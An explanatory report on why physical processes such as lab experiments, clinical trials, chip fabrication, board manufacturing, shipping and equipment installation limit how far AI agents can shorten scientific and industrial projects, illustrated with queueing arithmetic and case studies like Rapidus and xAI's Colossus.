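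Some of those steps can't run in parallel. The enzyme adds one building block at a time to each strand, and the machine must remove a chemical cap before the enzyme can add the next. AutoDNA made 78 strands. More equipment could make more strands at once, but a strand twice as long needs twice as many of these cycles.

Scheduling saved a lot of time elsewhere. While improving the enzyme reaction, AutoDNA's agents merged similar procedures so that the robots could pipette for all of them together, which cut the total time from almost 24 hours to under seven. In another test, three users asked for different experiments at the same time, and two needed the same heater. The agents moved one of these two experiments to another instrument that could hold the right temperature. The new schedule saved nearly three hours compared with running the experiments one after another.

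Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished the chemicals, and fixed a few equipment failures. AutoDNA worked only with DNA and RNA, not with living cells or animals, so it avoided the slowest parts of biology. According to 网易科技, the Stanford researcher James Zou wrote in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that AI might design a promising molecule in minutes, but that testing it still takes weeks or months. Zou also warned that instruments from different manufacturers use different software, so every new automated laboratory could become a separate engineering project.

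The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials, such as powders for batteries. It runs through the night, but a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop it until a graduate student wakes up and tries to fix the problem remotely. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The materials still have to bake in ovens, so most of that speedup probably comes from handling many samples around the clock.

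The A-Lab's best-known result, reported in *Nature* in 2023, was that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper later needed a correction. If a laboratory makes samples quickly but misidentifies them, the errors can misdirect its next rounds of experiments, so the critical path should also include the time needed to check results.

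Google's prototype ran into a similar problem on a smaller scale. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, an announcement from October 2026, presents agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and learn from the results. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a search for molecules that recognise the muscle protein myoglobin. The system seemed at first to have found a better molecule, but when it added control samples, they showed that the molecule didn't recognise myoglobin at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. An agent with better judgement could have included the controls from the start, without waiting for any data, which might have saved a round.

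Both Google and the AutoDNA team use simulation to avoid wasting experiments. In Google's system, every block of commands has to pass a simulation before the robots run it, according to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026). AutoDNA's simulator once detected a program that would have measured a sample before the robot had put the container into the instrument. These simulators track details such as liquid volumes and container positions, which is much easier than predicting how a molecule will behave. They prevent failed runs but don't replace the biological experiments. Google's researchers still review the designs and protocols and supervise the robots.

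*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2026) warns that making ideas easier to produce will move the backlog to laboratory experiments unless institutions find ways to manage the extra proposals. Ginkgo began selling laboratory runs to outside researchers in March 2026, starting at $39 each. But large new laboratories take years to build. Ginkgo is building one with 97 robots for the US Department of Energy, which plans to have it running by 2030.

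### Rentosertib and the length of human trials

Drug development has the longest waits because drugs eventually have to be tested in people. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite rentosertib, as it is now called, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to find both a protein to target and a molecule that blocks it. The company reported going from discovery to a candidate for preclinical testing in 18 months, instead of at least five to six years.

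Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021, and the first volunteer took the drug that November. A trial in 71 patients began in 2023, and its results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a larger, Phase 3 trial on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

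The whole project would then take 10 to 11 years, compared with about 14 or 15 if discovery took five to six years. Making discovery more than three times as fast therefore shortens the project by only about a quarter, and instant discovery would save only another year and a half.

Observing patients accounts for only part of the remaining time. In the main trials of nintedanib, an older drug for the same disease, doctors measured patients' lungs over 52 weeks. If the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib observes patients for as long, the two patient trials together will include about 15 months of observation per participant, out of roughly nine years between the candidate and approval. Preparing the trials, making the drug, finding patients and getting approval take much of the rest. Finding patients could become harder. Tomašev and colleagues point out that volunteers are limited, and that more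 personalised treatments would leave fewer suitable patients for each trial.

The observation period itself is long because the disease progresses slowly. Without treatment, patients lose roughly 200 millilitres of lung capacity a year. A drug that halved this loss would make a difference of 100 millilitres after a year but only about 23 after 12 weeks, which is easy to miss because each patient's measurements vary. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 19 times as many patients, if the measurements vary by the same amount. A company that could enrol that many would get an answer 40 weeks sooner, but it still wouldn't know whether the benefit lasts or whether the drug causes harm after months of use.

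## Fabricating parts, circuit boards and chips

An advanced chip takes about four months to make. That is longer than most studies of tumours in mice, which have to wait for the tumours to grow. The wafers spend most of the four months waiting for machines. Circuit boards and metal parts take days or weeks, and much of that is waiting too.

### Why a chip takes months

Factories called *fabs* build chips in layers on a *wafer*, a thin disc of silicon that holds hundreds of chips. For each layer, one machine deposits a film on the wafer. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical and projects a pattern onto it, and a third etches away the parts of the film that the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines clean, heat, polish and measure the wafer between these steps. An advanced chip takes more than a thousand steps, mostly in a fixed order because each layer sits on the one below.

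*Cycle time* is the time from a wafer's first step to its last. *Raw process time* is how long the same steps would take if the wafer never waited for a machine, an operator or transport. Fab managers divide cycle time by raw process time to get the *X-factor*. INFICON, which sells software to fabs, describes the X-factor as one of two main measures for comparing fabs. The other is the number of days per patterned layer. *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a Semiconductor Engineering article from about 2017, gives an average of 1 to 1.5. At that rate, a chip with 80 patterned layers takes 80 to 120 days.

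More recent figures are similar. Wang cites the Semiconductor Industry Association, which in 2021 put fabrication at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus says 120 days is typical for the 2-nanometre generation, the most advanced in production in 2026. X-factors between 2.5 and 5 are common, so a 120-day cycle time would include 24 to 48 days of processing and 72 to 96 days of waiting.

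Even the raw process time includes some waiting as well as physical processing. Wafers usually travel in boxes of up to 25, and each boxful is called a *lot*. If a machine handles one wafer at a time and takes two minutes for each, a full lot takes 50 minutes, and each wafer spends 48 of them waiting in the box.

Fab owners accept the waiting because their machines are so expensive that they want to keep them busy. In the simple queue from the first section, jobs got through five times as fast when the machine was busy half the time as when it was busy 90% of the time. A fab could therefore eliminate most of its waiting by nearly doubling its number of machines, but each would then produce little more than half as much.

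Better scheduling is a cheaper way to shorten cycle times. For more than 20 years, INFICON's FabTime website asked visitors what contributed most to cycle time in their fab. In INFICON's *Commonly Reported Wafer Fab Cycle Time Contributors*, the most common answers were broken-down machines (50 mentions), heavily loaded machines (46), variability (41) and steps that only one machine can do (27). Visitors to such a site are probably more worried about queues than most, but all four answers describe working practices or a shortage of equipment. Critical Manufacturing sells factory software, and its *Understanding acceptable cycle times in semiconductor fabs and how to improve them* argues that better software can shorten cycle times without reducing the number of wafers a fab starts, using the example of a lot that ships after 80 days instead of 130. An AI agent that predicted breakdowns and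 planned the route of every lot might shorten cycle times in a similar way, though the physical steps would take as long as before.

Faster machines alone haven't shortened cycle times. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that chip complexity had grown faster than tool productivity, so chips took much longer to make even in better-run factories.

### Why every lot can't have priority

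Fabs move urgent lots, known as *hot lots*, to the front of each queue. The table shows the effect at one machine that is busy 90% of the time, where jobs arrive at random and take an hour on average. Hot lots don't interrupt a job that has already started.

| Share of lots with priority | Average wait with priority | Average wait without priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9 hours |
| 5% | 0.9 hours | 9.4 hours |
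| 50% | 1.6 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 90% | 4.7 hours | 47 hours |
| All | 9 hours | – |

The average over all lots is nine hours in every row, because priority changes only the order of the queue. When one lot in 20 has priority, its owner saves about eight hours at this machine and everyone else loses less than half an hour. Giving every lot priority saves no time.

In a real fab, hot lots also reduce throughput. Operators may keep a machine idle because a hot lot is about to arrive, or run a furnace half empty instead of waiting for more wafers. Fabs therefore limit the number of hot lots and charge extra for them. An agent with enough money could pay for priority, but if a thousand agents tried this, they would mostly delay one another.

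### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus, which has large subsidies from the Japanese government, says it can shorten production for all its customers. At a conference in August 2025, it said its fab would cut the cycle time for 2-nanometre chips from the typical 120 days to 50, and to 15 for hot lots, the batches given priority (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*). With a 50-day cycle, a project that needed several rounds of chips could fit about seven into a year instead of three.

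Rapidus attributes the gain to processing wafers one at a time. Most machines in a modern fab already do this, but some furnaces and cleaning baths treat many wafers together. Suppose a furnace holds 100 wafers and runs for four hours. Four lots of 25 have to arrive before it starts, so the first may wait for hours. A machine that heats one wafer in five minutes can start immediately, but it finishes only 12 wafers an hour, compared with the furnace's 25, so the fab would need about two of them to match the furnace.

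Single-wafer machines also let engineers learn from mistakes faster. According to Design & Reuse, engineers can adjust the process on one wafer, inspect it, and apply the change to later wafers if it worked. Ishimaru of Rapidus makes a similar argument in slides that plot experiment duration against the number of settings tested. Trying three values for each of four settings requires testing 81 combinations. Because every wafer in a furnace run gets the same treatment, the furnace would need 81 runs, or 13.5 days, while the single-wafer machine would need less than seven hours.

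Rapidus hopes this will help it raise its *yield*, the share of chips that work. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* says an advanced process now takes about a year to reach a commercial yield, and that Rapidus aims to do so in three to six months.

A shorter cycle time can also limit the damage from a fault. Rapidus plans to process 25,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the fab would contain about 100,000 unfinished wafers with a cycle time of 120 days, and about 42,000 with a cycle time of 50 days. If a fault in an early step shows up only in the final test, all the wafers started since then may have it. INFICON's *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* makes the same point about finding equipment problems sooner.

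Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* says single-wafer equipment is more complex and expensive and processes fewer wafers per machine. It adds that this could even lengthen production cycles, because longer queues form at slower machines unless the fab buys more of them.

Rapidus's figures suggest that queues would remain. If a hot lot hardly ever waits, its 15 days are close to the raw process time. An ordinary lot would then spend about 35 of its 50 days waiting, with an X-factor of 3.3. Single-wafer processing removes the wait for a furnace to fill, but wafers still have to wait for busy machines. Reaching 50 days in a full fab would probably also require good scheduling and spare machines.

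Rapidus had working transistors in July 2025, 12 days after its first lot entered the fab, according to Converge Digest. This is the best early evidence for its speed, but a test transistor doesn't need all the wiring layers of a finished chip, and a new fab with very few wafers in it has almost no queues. The result makes a short raw process time plausible, but it doesn't show that a busy fab could deliver chips that quickly.

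Progress since then has been mixed. In August 2026, Rapidus's president, Atsuyoshi Koike, said that mass production was on schedule and promised very fast prototypes (AsiaAI.FYI, *Rapidus's 2nm Strategy*, 2026). By November, the company was reportedly struggling to make working memory cells from its transistors (Shilov, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026). In December, it postponed mass production of its high-performance AI chips to fiscal 2028 or later, but still planned to start making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028 (Faisal, *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, 2026).

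Rapidus postponed shipments because customers wanted better performance, which meant improving the design kit, the rules and data customers need to design chips for its process. The time wafers spend in the fab wasn't the main cause. 凤凰网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026), a Chinese news report, also mentions problems with stable production and slow improvement of the memory cells. Rapidus's Taiwanese competitor TSMC had been making 2-nanometre chips in volume for Apple since the summer.

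Because Rapidus hasn't begun mass production, nobody knows whether it can achieve 50 days when its fab is full. The trouble with memory cells also shows that shorter rounds let engineers test more solutions but don't ensure that they find one that works. About 16 months passed between the first working transistors and the November report, long enough for ten rounds of 50 days or more than 30 of 15 days.

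### From writing a chip design to checking it

Before a fab can start making a chip, engineers have to write the design, check that it works correctly, and turn it into a physical layout that fits and runs fast enough. AI agents can write the code for a circuit in minutes. Wang's *Between Spark and Silicon* argues that this mostly moves the delay from writing the design to checking it.

In Wang's example from the first section, writing takes 20 of every 100 units of time, coordination and review take 10, and checks take 70. If an agent writes 20 times as fast, the total falls to 81, and checks take up 86% of it. The next big saving comes from not repeating checks whose results still hold. If engineers need to redo only a quarter of the checks, and keeping track of which ones takes four units, the total falls to 32.5. If a change affects everything, they have to redo all the checks and the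 total is 85, four more than without the record-keeping.

A small change to a chip design can require more rechecking than a large one. Changing one line of code for a signal that reaches many parts of the chip can alter the timing of the whole layout, while rewriting a large block may leave the rest unaffected. An agent can also make the same mistake in its tests as in its design. For example, if it misunderstands how a buffer should behave when the next circuit is busy, it may write a faulty buffer and a test that the buffer passes.

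Agents can speed up checking too. Wang cites a claim by Cadence, a design-software company, that one validation task went from five weeks to less than a day. Synopsys, a competitor, reports that one workflow produced validated code up to 50 times as fast. These are the companies' own figures for selected tasks. If checking speeds up as much as writing, fabrication becomes the main delay.

Checking well can save more time than checking quickly, because a faulty chip has to be fabricated again. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14% of chip projects reported success with their first silicon, and 75% ran late. The table treats Wang's units as days and adds fabrication time. For simplicity, it leaves out the time to find and fix the fault before the second run.

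| Change from the original project | Design (days) | Fabrication (days) | Total (days) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2 × 120 | 340 | 1 |
| Writing 20 times as fast | 81 | 2 × 120 | 321 | 1.06 |
| Also redoing only a quarter of the checks | 32.5 | 2 × 120 | 272.5 | 1.25 |
| Also getting the chip right first time | 32.5 | 120 | 152.5 | 2.2 |
| Also using a 50-day fab | 32.5 | 50 | 82.5 | 4.1 |

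Avoiding the second run saves 120 days, which is longer than the original design took. An agent that spent an extra month on analysis and simulation to avoid it would still finish about 90 days sooner. This supports the view that better reasoning reduces the number of experiments needed, provided that the simulations are good enough to reveal the faults.

Faster computing also speeds up some of the preparation for fabrication. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys reported a 40- to 60-fold speedup in certain calculations for the masks that carry the chip patterns. Wang points out that this doesn't make the machines process wafers any faster.

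### A circuit board designed by AI

Circuit boards, which carry finished chips, take much less time to make than the chips themselves. Quilter, a company whose AI software arranges the components on a board and draws the connections between them, documented a complete project in 2025 in which an engineer used the software to lay out a small computer. The computer had 843 components on two boards, a processor module and a larger baseboard.

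According to Quilter's *Project Speedrun*, professional designers quoted 428 hours to do the layout by hand. The software ran for 27 hours, and an engineer spent another 38.5 hours, about an eleventh of the quoted time, cleaning up the result. Quilter says the whole design took less than a week. A manufacturer then made the baseboard in three days and assembled it in another three, at standard commercial rates.

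The table compares the baseboard's manufacturing schedule under the two approaches, in eight-hour working days. It uses five days for "less than a week", and the two days of testing are an assumption.

| Stage | Layout by hand | Layout with Quilter |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of both boards | 53.5 | 5 |
| Making the bare board | 3 | 3 |
| Assembly | 3 | 3 |
| First tests | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 61.5 | 13 |

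Layout is about 11 times as fast, but the whole project is only 4.7 times as fast. Instant layout would make the project 7.7 times as fast. If two people had laid out the two boards at the same time, the manual layout would have taken 30 days, and the project's speedup would have been 2.9 times.

The true gain was probably smaller, because the processor module took longer to make than the baseboard. The module's copper lines were only about 0.05 millimetres wide, so the manufacturer had to use a more advanced process with extra rounds of pressing and drilling. If making and assembling the module took 15 days, for example, the whole project would have gone 3.2 times as fast.

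The project also started with a finished circuit. The engineers copied a published design by the chipmaker NXP and had already built the human-designed boards to check the circuit and the parts (Quilter, 2025). This earlier round makes it less impressive that the AI-designed boards worked the first time. If both approaches included such a round, with six days to make the boards and two to test them, the gain would fall from 4.7 to 3.3 times.

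VentureBeat's *Quilter's AI just designed an 843-part Linux computer* cites research by Quilter that found only about 10% of new boards work correctly in their first version. Projects typically plan for three to five redesigns, according to I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World’s First Computer Designed by AI*. If each round takes five days to correct the design, six to make the board and two to test it, four rounds add 52 days. Instant corrections would reduce this to 32 days, and any further reduction would depend on faster manufacturing or fewer mistakes.

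Much of the remaining work fell outside layout and physical production. In *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026), Quilter and the manufacturer describe 58 questions from the manufacturer's review of the files. Only ten concerned the physical design, and most of those arose because the reviewers had checked the boards against the rules for a cheaper process. The other 48 were about documents, part numbers, component outlines and supplies. For instance, a connector went out of stock, and its replacement had a different shape.

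An agent could deal with most of these questions quickly by comparing every part with its datasheet and agreeing the production rules before placing the order. That might save more time than improving the layout further. But it can't restock a missing connector, so it would have to check supplies early or design for parts that are easy to replace.

Some companies now sell faster production. ProvenMetal, a start-up founded to assemble boards in days instead of weeks, says customers lose time to quotes, design reviews, buying parts and assembly. Altium's *PCB Manufacturers Offering the Shortest Turnaround Times* notes that local manufacturers ship sooner but generally charge more. The physical steps, such as pressing the layers together, plating the holes and hardening the coating, each take hours, and some manufacturers can make simple boards in 24 hours. Most of a three-day schedule for a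 simple board therefore comes from queueing and customary practice. The processor module takes longer even when no other orders are waiting, because each extra round of pressing and drilling adds time.

### Machined, printed and cast metal

Machining removes metal from a solid block with a fast-moving cutter. The bracket in the first section took nine days to arrive. Suppose a machinist spent an hour writing the cutting program and an hour setting up the machine, which then cut for 40 minutes. Queues, overnight closures and transport would account for more than eight of the nine days. An agent could write the program, and a robot could load the machine at night. The 40 minutes of cutting time are harder to shorten, because cutting faster heats the tool and wears it out sooner, especially in hard metals such as titanium.

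People are often the scarce resource. Saville (2026), in *The Universal Bottleneck*, counts 354,800 machinists in the United States, 30% of them over 55. Saville has a commercial interest in the shortage because he runs CloudNC, which sells software for programming machine tools. Still, the shortage does help explain why short jobs can have long lead times.

Metal printing needs much less setup for complicated shapes. Lasers melt a thin layer of powder into the shape of the part, the machine spreads another layer on top, and the process repeats. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, used metal printing to make two rocket engines, each with about two tonnes of thrust. Its software, Noyron, designs engines from performance requirements using built-in rules of physics and engineering. Both engines went from specification to first ignition in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's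 *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* reports that another company printed them from a copper alloy.

This round was very fast for a rocket engine, since it included design, printing and the first test. It doesn't show how much time the software saved, because LEAP 71 didn't make the same engines by hand for comparison. A brief firing also proves much less than the long series of tests an engine needs before it can carry a payload.

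Printing takes a larger share of the time when the engine is bigger. LEAP 71's next engine is a metre tall and has ten times the thrust. Stevenson, in *Noyron Computational Engineering Produces Record-Scale 3D Printed Rocket Engine*, reports that printing it took 289 hours, or 12 days, on a machine with ten lasers. Even if design were instant, a round would take at least 12 days on that machine. Aspire Space (2026), which plans to use the engine in a spacecraft, announced in March that the engine was finished and scheduled for a test firing later in the year. The wait for a test could therefore be much longer than the printing.

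More lasers would shorten the melting, but not the time needed to spread the powder. If each layer is 0.06 millimetres thick and takes ten seconds to spread, a metre of height needs about 16,700 layers and 46 hours of spreading. Doubling the number of lasers could then cut the job from 12 days to seven, if all of them stayed busy. Melting the metal faster can also leave holes in it or let heat build up and warp the part, which lowers the yield.

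Saville's main examples of physical limits are cast and polished parts. The most heat-resistant blades in a gas turbine are single crystals of metal, which take 48 to 72 hours to solidify. But Saville reports turbine backlogs of seven years, about 850 times the longest solidification time. Even with a huge mobilisation, he expects the turbine shortage to last four to five years, partly because new foundries need two to three years to reduce the number of blades they reject.

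Slow solidification doesn't explain this learning period well. A foundry that cast and inspected one batch a week could complete more than 100 rounds in two years, or try many variations at once. If the hard part is working out why blades fail, a better reasoner might shorten the learning period considerably, though each new blade would still take two or three days to solidify.

Mirrors for the lithography machines that pattern advanced chips have a longer minimum production time, because technicians polish and measure each mirror repeatedly, which takes weeks. Saville estimates that doubling the output of lithography machines would take five to seven years. He acknowledges that more polishing equipment would produce more mirrors per month, but the first mirror from a new polishing line would still take weeks.

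## Shipping and installing equipment

A finished chip or mirror is useful only after someone delivers, connects and tests it. Data centres, which house large numbers of computers, are a good example because they need everything from small brackets to transformers that weigh hundreds of tonnes.

Suppose a data centre near Los Angeles orders a cooling unit from a factory near Shanghai. The unit is a two-tonne cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers that carries heat away from the computers. The table gives illustrative times in days.

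| Route | Queue at the factory | Making the unit | Transport | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By sea | 60 | 10 | 30 | 8 | 108 |
| By air | 60 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 83 |
| By air, no queue | 0 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 23 |
| From a local warehouse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The eight days of installation start with half a day to unload the cabinet and move it into place. A crew then spends two days bolting it down and connecting the pipes and wires, two days flushing out dirt and checking for leaks, and three and a half days filling the system, starting the pumps and testing them under load. The crew has to do these steps in order because the pumps can't run until the pipes are clean and full.

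### Crossing the Pacific

Container ships usually take about two weeks to sail the roughly 5,700 nautical miles from Shanghai to Los Angeles, and aircraft take about 12 hours. For door-to-door delivery, it is reasonable to plan on a month by sea or five days by air, though both vary with the season and the service.

| Stage | By sea (days) | By air (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Trip to the port or airport, and waiting to leave | 6 | 2 |
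| Crossing | 15 | 0.5 |
| Unloading, customs and collection | 6 | 2 |
| Delivery to the site | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 5 |

If the lorries at both ends drive for six hours in total, the unit is moving for about half of the journey time by sea but only 15% by air.

Schedules and ship size explain much of the waiting at ports. If a ship leaves once a week, a container that arrives at a random time waits three and a half days on average. Bigger ships carry more cargo per trip but take longer to unload. Five cranes that each move 25 containers an hour need 80 hours to unload 10,000 containers, so the last one comes off more than three days after the first.

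Ships could also sail faster. The crossing takes 15 days at 16 knots and 10 days at 24 knots, but the fuel a ship burns per mile rises roughly with the square of its speed, so the faster trip needs about 2.25 times as much. A few express services burn extra fuel to cross in about 11 days.

Faster aircraft would save little time. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes plans to carry cargo between major cities on its Starship rocket, but even an instantaneous crossing would only cut the five-day journey to four and a half days. Better handling on the ground could save much more.

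### Which cargo can fly

Air freight across the Pacific often costs several dollars a kilogram, at least ten times as much as sea freight, but flying expensive equipment can still save money. Suppose a rack of AI servers weighs 1.5 tonnes, costs $3 million and loses its value evenly over five years. It loses about $1,600 of value each day in transit, so arriving 25 days sooner saves about $41,000. Flying it costs $7,500 at $5 a kilogram. Cement and ordinary steel are worth too little per kilogram to justify the cost of air freight.

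Air freight is also useful when one part is late. If a project needs 1,000 deliveries and each has a 99% chance of arriving on time, the chance that they all arrive on time is 0.004%, assuming delays are independent. An agent that tracked every order could spot likely delays early and fly in replacements for just those parts.

Some equipment can't travel by air. A large cargo aircraft carries somewhat more than 100 tonnes, and the cargo has to fit through the door. The biggest power transformers weigh several hundred tonnes, so they travel by ship, then on special railway wagons or slow trailers with many axles. Large gas turbines usually travel the same way. Fire-safety rules make it impractical to fly the container-sized batteries that many data centres now use.

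Stocking equipment in a local warehouse avoids the wait for long-distance shipping, but someone has to predict months ahead what customers will need. A nearby workshop can make simple parts out of common materials when they are needed, working from a file sent to it. If a mounting bracket doesn't fit, an agent can redesign it in minutes, and a workshop with free machines can cut a new one the same day. The same workshop can't make a pump motor, a transformer core or a chip, and it needs a stock of metal that was shipped in beforehand.

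### Transformers and gas turbines

Shipping accounts for very little of the wait for the heaviest equipment, even on the slowest ship. To connect to the grid, a data centre needs large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, surveyed industry leaders and found that buyers wait up to four years for large power transformers, twice as long as in 2021 (IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*).

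Other estimates of transformer lead times vary widely. Rystad Energy's *Demand surges, supply strains* (2026) puts them at more than 160 weeks, or about three years, but Rystad's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most units and more than 24 for the largest. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reports a US average of about 128 weeks, and three to five years for the biggest units. The figures probably cover different sizes and markets, but all are far longer than the roughly three months Binder gives for making a transformer.

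The three months of production include winding the copper coils, stacking the steel core and drying the paper insulation in a vacuum oven for days. None of these steps became twice as slow after 2021, so if the wait really rose from two years to four, at least two of those years come from extra orders or shortages of parts and materials. The other 45 months of a four-year wait are mostly time in a queue.

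Gas turbines, which data centres increasingly buy to generate their own electricity, have even longer queues. *The IEA Weighs in*, a summary of the agency's 2026 research, gives a lead time of five years. The US manufacturer GE Vernova had a backlog of 100 gigawatts in early 2026, according to The Next Web, and has aimed to make about 20 gigawatts of turbines a year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about five years, and a new customer would wait that long however quickly workers could build the turbine itself.

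The queue for gas turbines was still growing. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites estimates by the research firm Wood Mackenzie that orders reached 110 gigawatts in late 2025, while factories could make at most 60 to 70. If 110 gigawatts is a yearly rate, the backlog grows by about 45 gigawatts a year and the wait by about eight months.

The time needed to make one turbine is harder to find. Clean Power Press, an unsigned trade site and therefore a weak source, says buyers waited 18 to 24 months for a large turbine before 2022. That wait included an ordinary queue, so making one turbine should take at most two years. That would leave at least three years of today's five-year wait as extra waiting.

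Thinking faster doesn't move an agent up this queue, but it can let the agent order sooner. If people would spend six months designing a power plant before ordering its turbine, an agent that finishes the design in a few days cuts the total wait from five and a half years to about five. It could also buy a cancelled order or a used turbine. EdgeConneX, which builds data centres, says it agrees purchases of slow-to-arrive equipment and reserves power in advance. As with urgent lots in a chip factory, these methods work for a few buyers but not for everyone at once.

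Rystad Energy expected manufacturers to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer capacity in 2026, which should shorten the queue. But *The IEA Weighs in* describes manufacturers as cautious about building many new factories, because they could have too much capacity if demand falls.

### How xAI built Colossus in 122 days

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is the best-known example of very fast installation. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built it to train AI models. On 2 September 2024, Musk announced that the first 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, were online after 122 days "from start to finish" (Fortune, 2024). xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says others had told the company to expect 24 months. According to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips, training began 19 days after the first rack arrived on the floor.

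Satellite images and company disclosures broadly support the 122-day figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. Counting from that date gives a total of 131 days.

However, xAI reused the shell of a former Electrolux appliance factory and didn't wait for a full grid connection. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that much of the electricity came from portable gas generators. Epoch AI's images show a second substation nearly connected in March 2025, six months after Musk's announcement, and a third with cables to the building by February 2026. The 122 days also don't include the roughly four months it takes to fabricate an advanced chip.

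Typical figures show how much time the building and the generators saved. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for building a shell in most US markets and an average of four years for getting power. That average includes approvals as well as physical work. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. The table combines these figures, using the midpoint of 21 months for the shell and assuming the wait for power starts on the first day.

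| Starting point | Shell (months) | Fitting out (months) | Wait for power (months) | Project (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty land, grid power | 21 | 5 | 48 | 48 |
| Empty land, temporary power | 21 | 5 | – | 26 |
| Existing building, temporary power | 0 | 5 | – | 5 |

In the first row, building the shell twice as fast saves no time because the project is waiting for power. In the last row, a typical project already takes only five months. xAI's four months therefore look less exceptional compared with the fitting-out time than with the 24 months it quotes, although supplying and cooling 100,000 GPUs in four months was still unusually fast. SpaceX compares the 122 days with a benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data centre, but that benchmark is for a site with no existing buildings.

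The largest data centres also tend to be built faster than the averages suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that gigawatt-scale sites in Epoch AI's data take from just over a year to about 3.6 years. SynMax, which tracked 138 projects by satellite, found that the construction method affected build speed more than the company did. Meta built the fastest project, but its 11 projects were slower on average than the industry's.

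xAI's second Memphis data centre shows how much a reported build time depends on when the clock starts. SpaceX says it brought the first cluster of Colossus II online in 91 days. But Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has crews clearing land beside an existing building on 28 February 2025, and the first cluster with power by 19 October, 233 days later. That is still about half of the 15 months that comparable clusters took, according to figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

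Power also seems to have been one of the last things to arrive there. By 8 September, the site had enough chillers for 200 megawatts, but workers hadn't fully connected the gas turbines just across the border in Mississippi. The turbines looked connected in the next image, taken 41 days later. With large turbines scarce, xAI plans to spend $2 billion on mobile ones over three years, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

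Other companies can copy this only while suitable buildings and generators are available. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that a data centre running on its own gas power needs generating capacity 30 to 70% above its demand to keep the supply reliable. Because turbines are scarce, the IEA doubts that on-site gas power is necessarily faster for large projects.

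### Working in parallel and switching on

Many crews can install racks at the same time. If each rack at Colossus held 64 GPUs, 100,000 GPUs filled about 1,560 racks. Suppose a crew needs four hours to position a rack and connect its power, network and cooling. One crew working without a break would need 260 days to install them all, and 50 crews would need just over five days.

Suppliers can assemble and test racks in factories while builders are still preparing the hall. This work takes as long as before, but it is no longer on the critical path. Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories* describes Colossus as built from repeated standard racks with built-in liquid cooling. Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* explains that the servers have hose connectors that a technician can release with one hand.

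Switching the equipment on is harder to do in parallel. Electricians check the insulation before they apply high voltage, then power up the transformers, the switchboards and the racks in turn. Coolant has to flow before the servers run at full power. Technicians then run the servers under heavy load for a day or more to find weak parts, and finally test the whole network together.

If these steps take eight days, 50 crews can install and switch on 1,560 racks in about 13 days. Using 200 crews would cut this only to about nine days. Technicians can save more time by testing the first racks while crews install the rest, but they can't test the whole network until the last rack is installed.

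A large transformer takes days to prepare for use after it arrives. It usually travels without its oil to save weight. Workers at the site attach the cooling radiators and insulated terminals, pump out the air, fill the tank with oil, and let it stand so that the oil soaks into the insulation and bubbles escape. Switching the transformer on too early could destroy it, and replacing it takes years.

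A fast agent could help most when a test fails. Suppose technicians have to fix ten faults one after another because each hides the next. If people need eight hours to diagnose each fault and two hours to replace a part and repeat the test, the job takes 100 hours. An agent that diagnoses faults 50 times as fast would cut the total to just under 22 hours.

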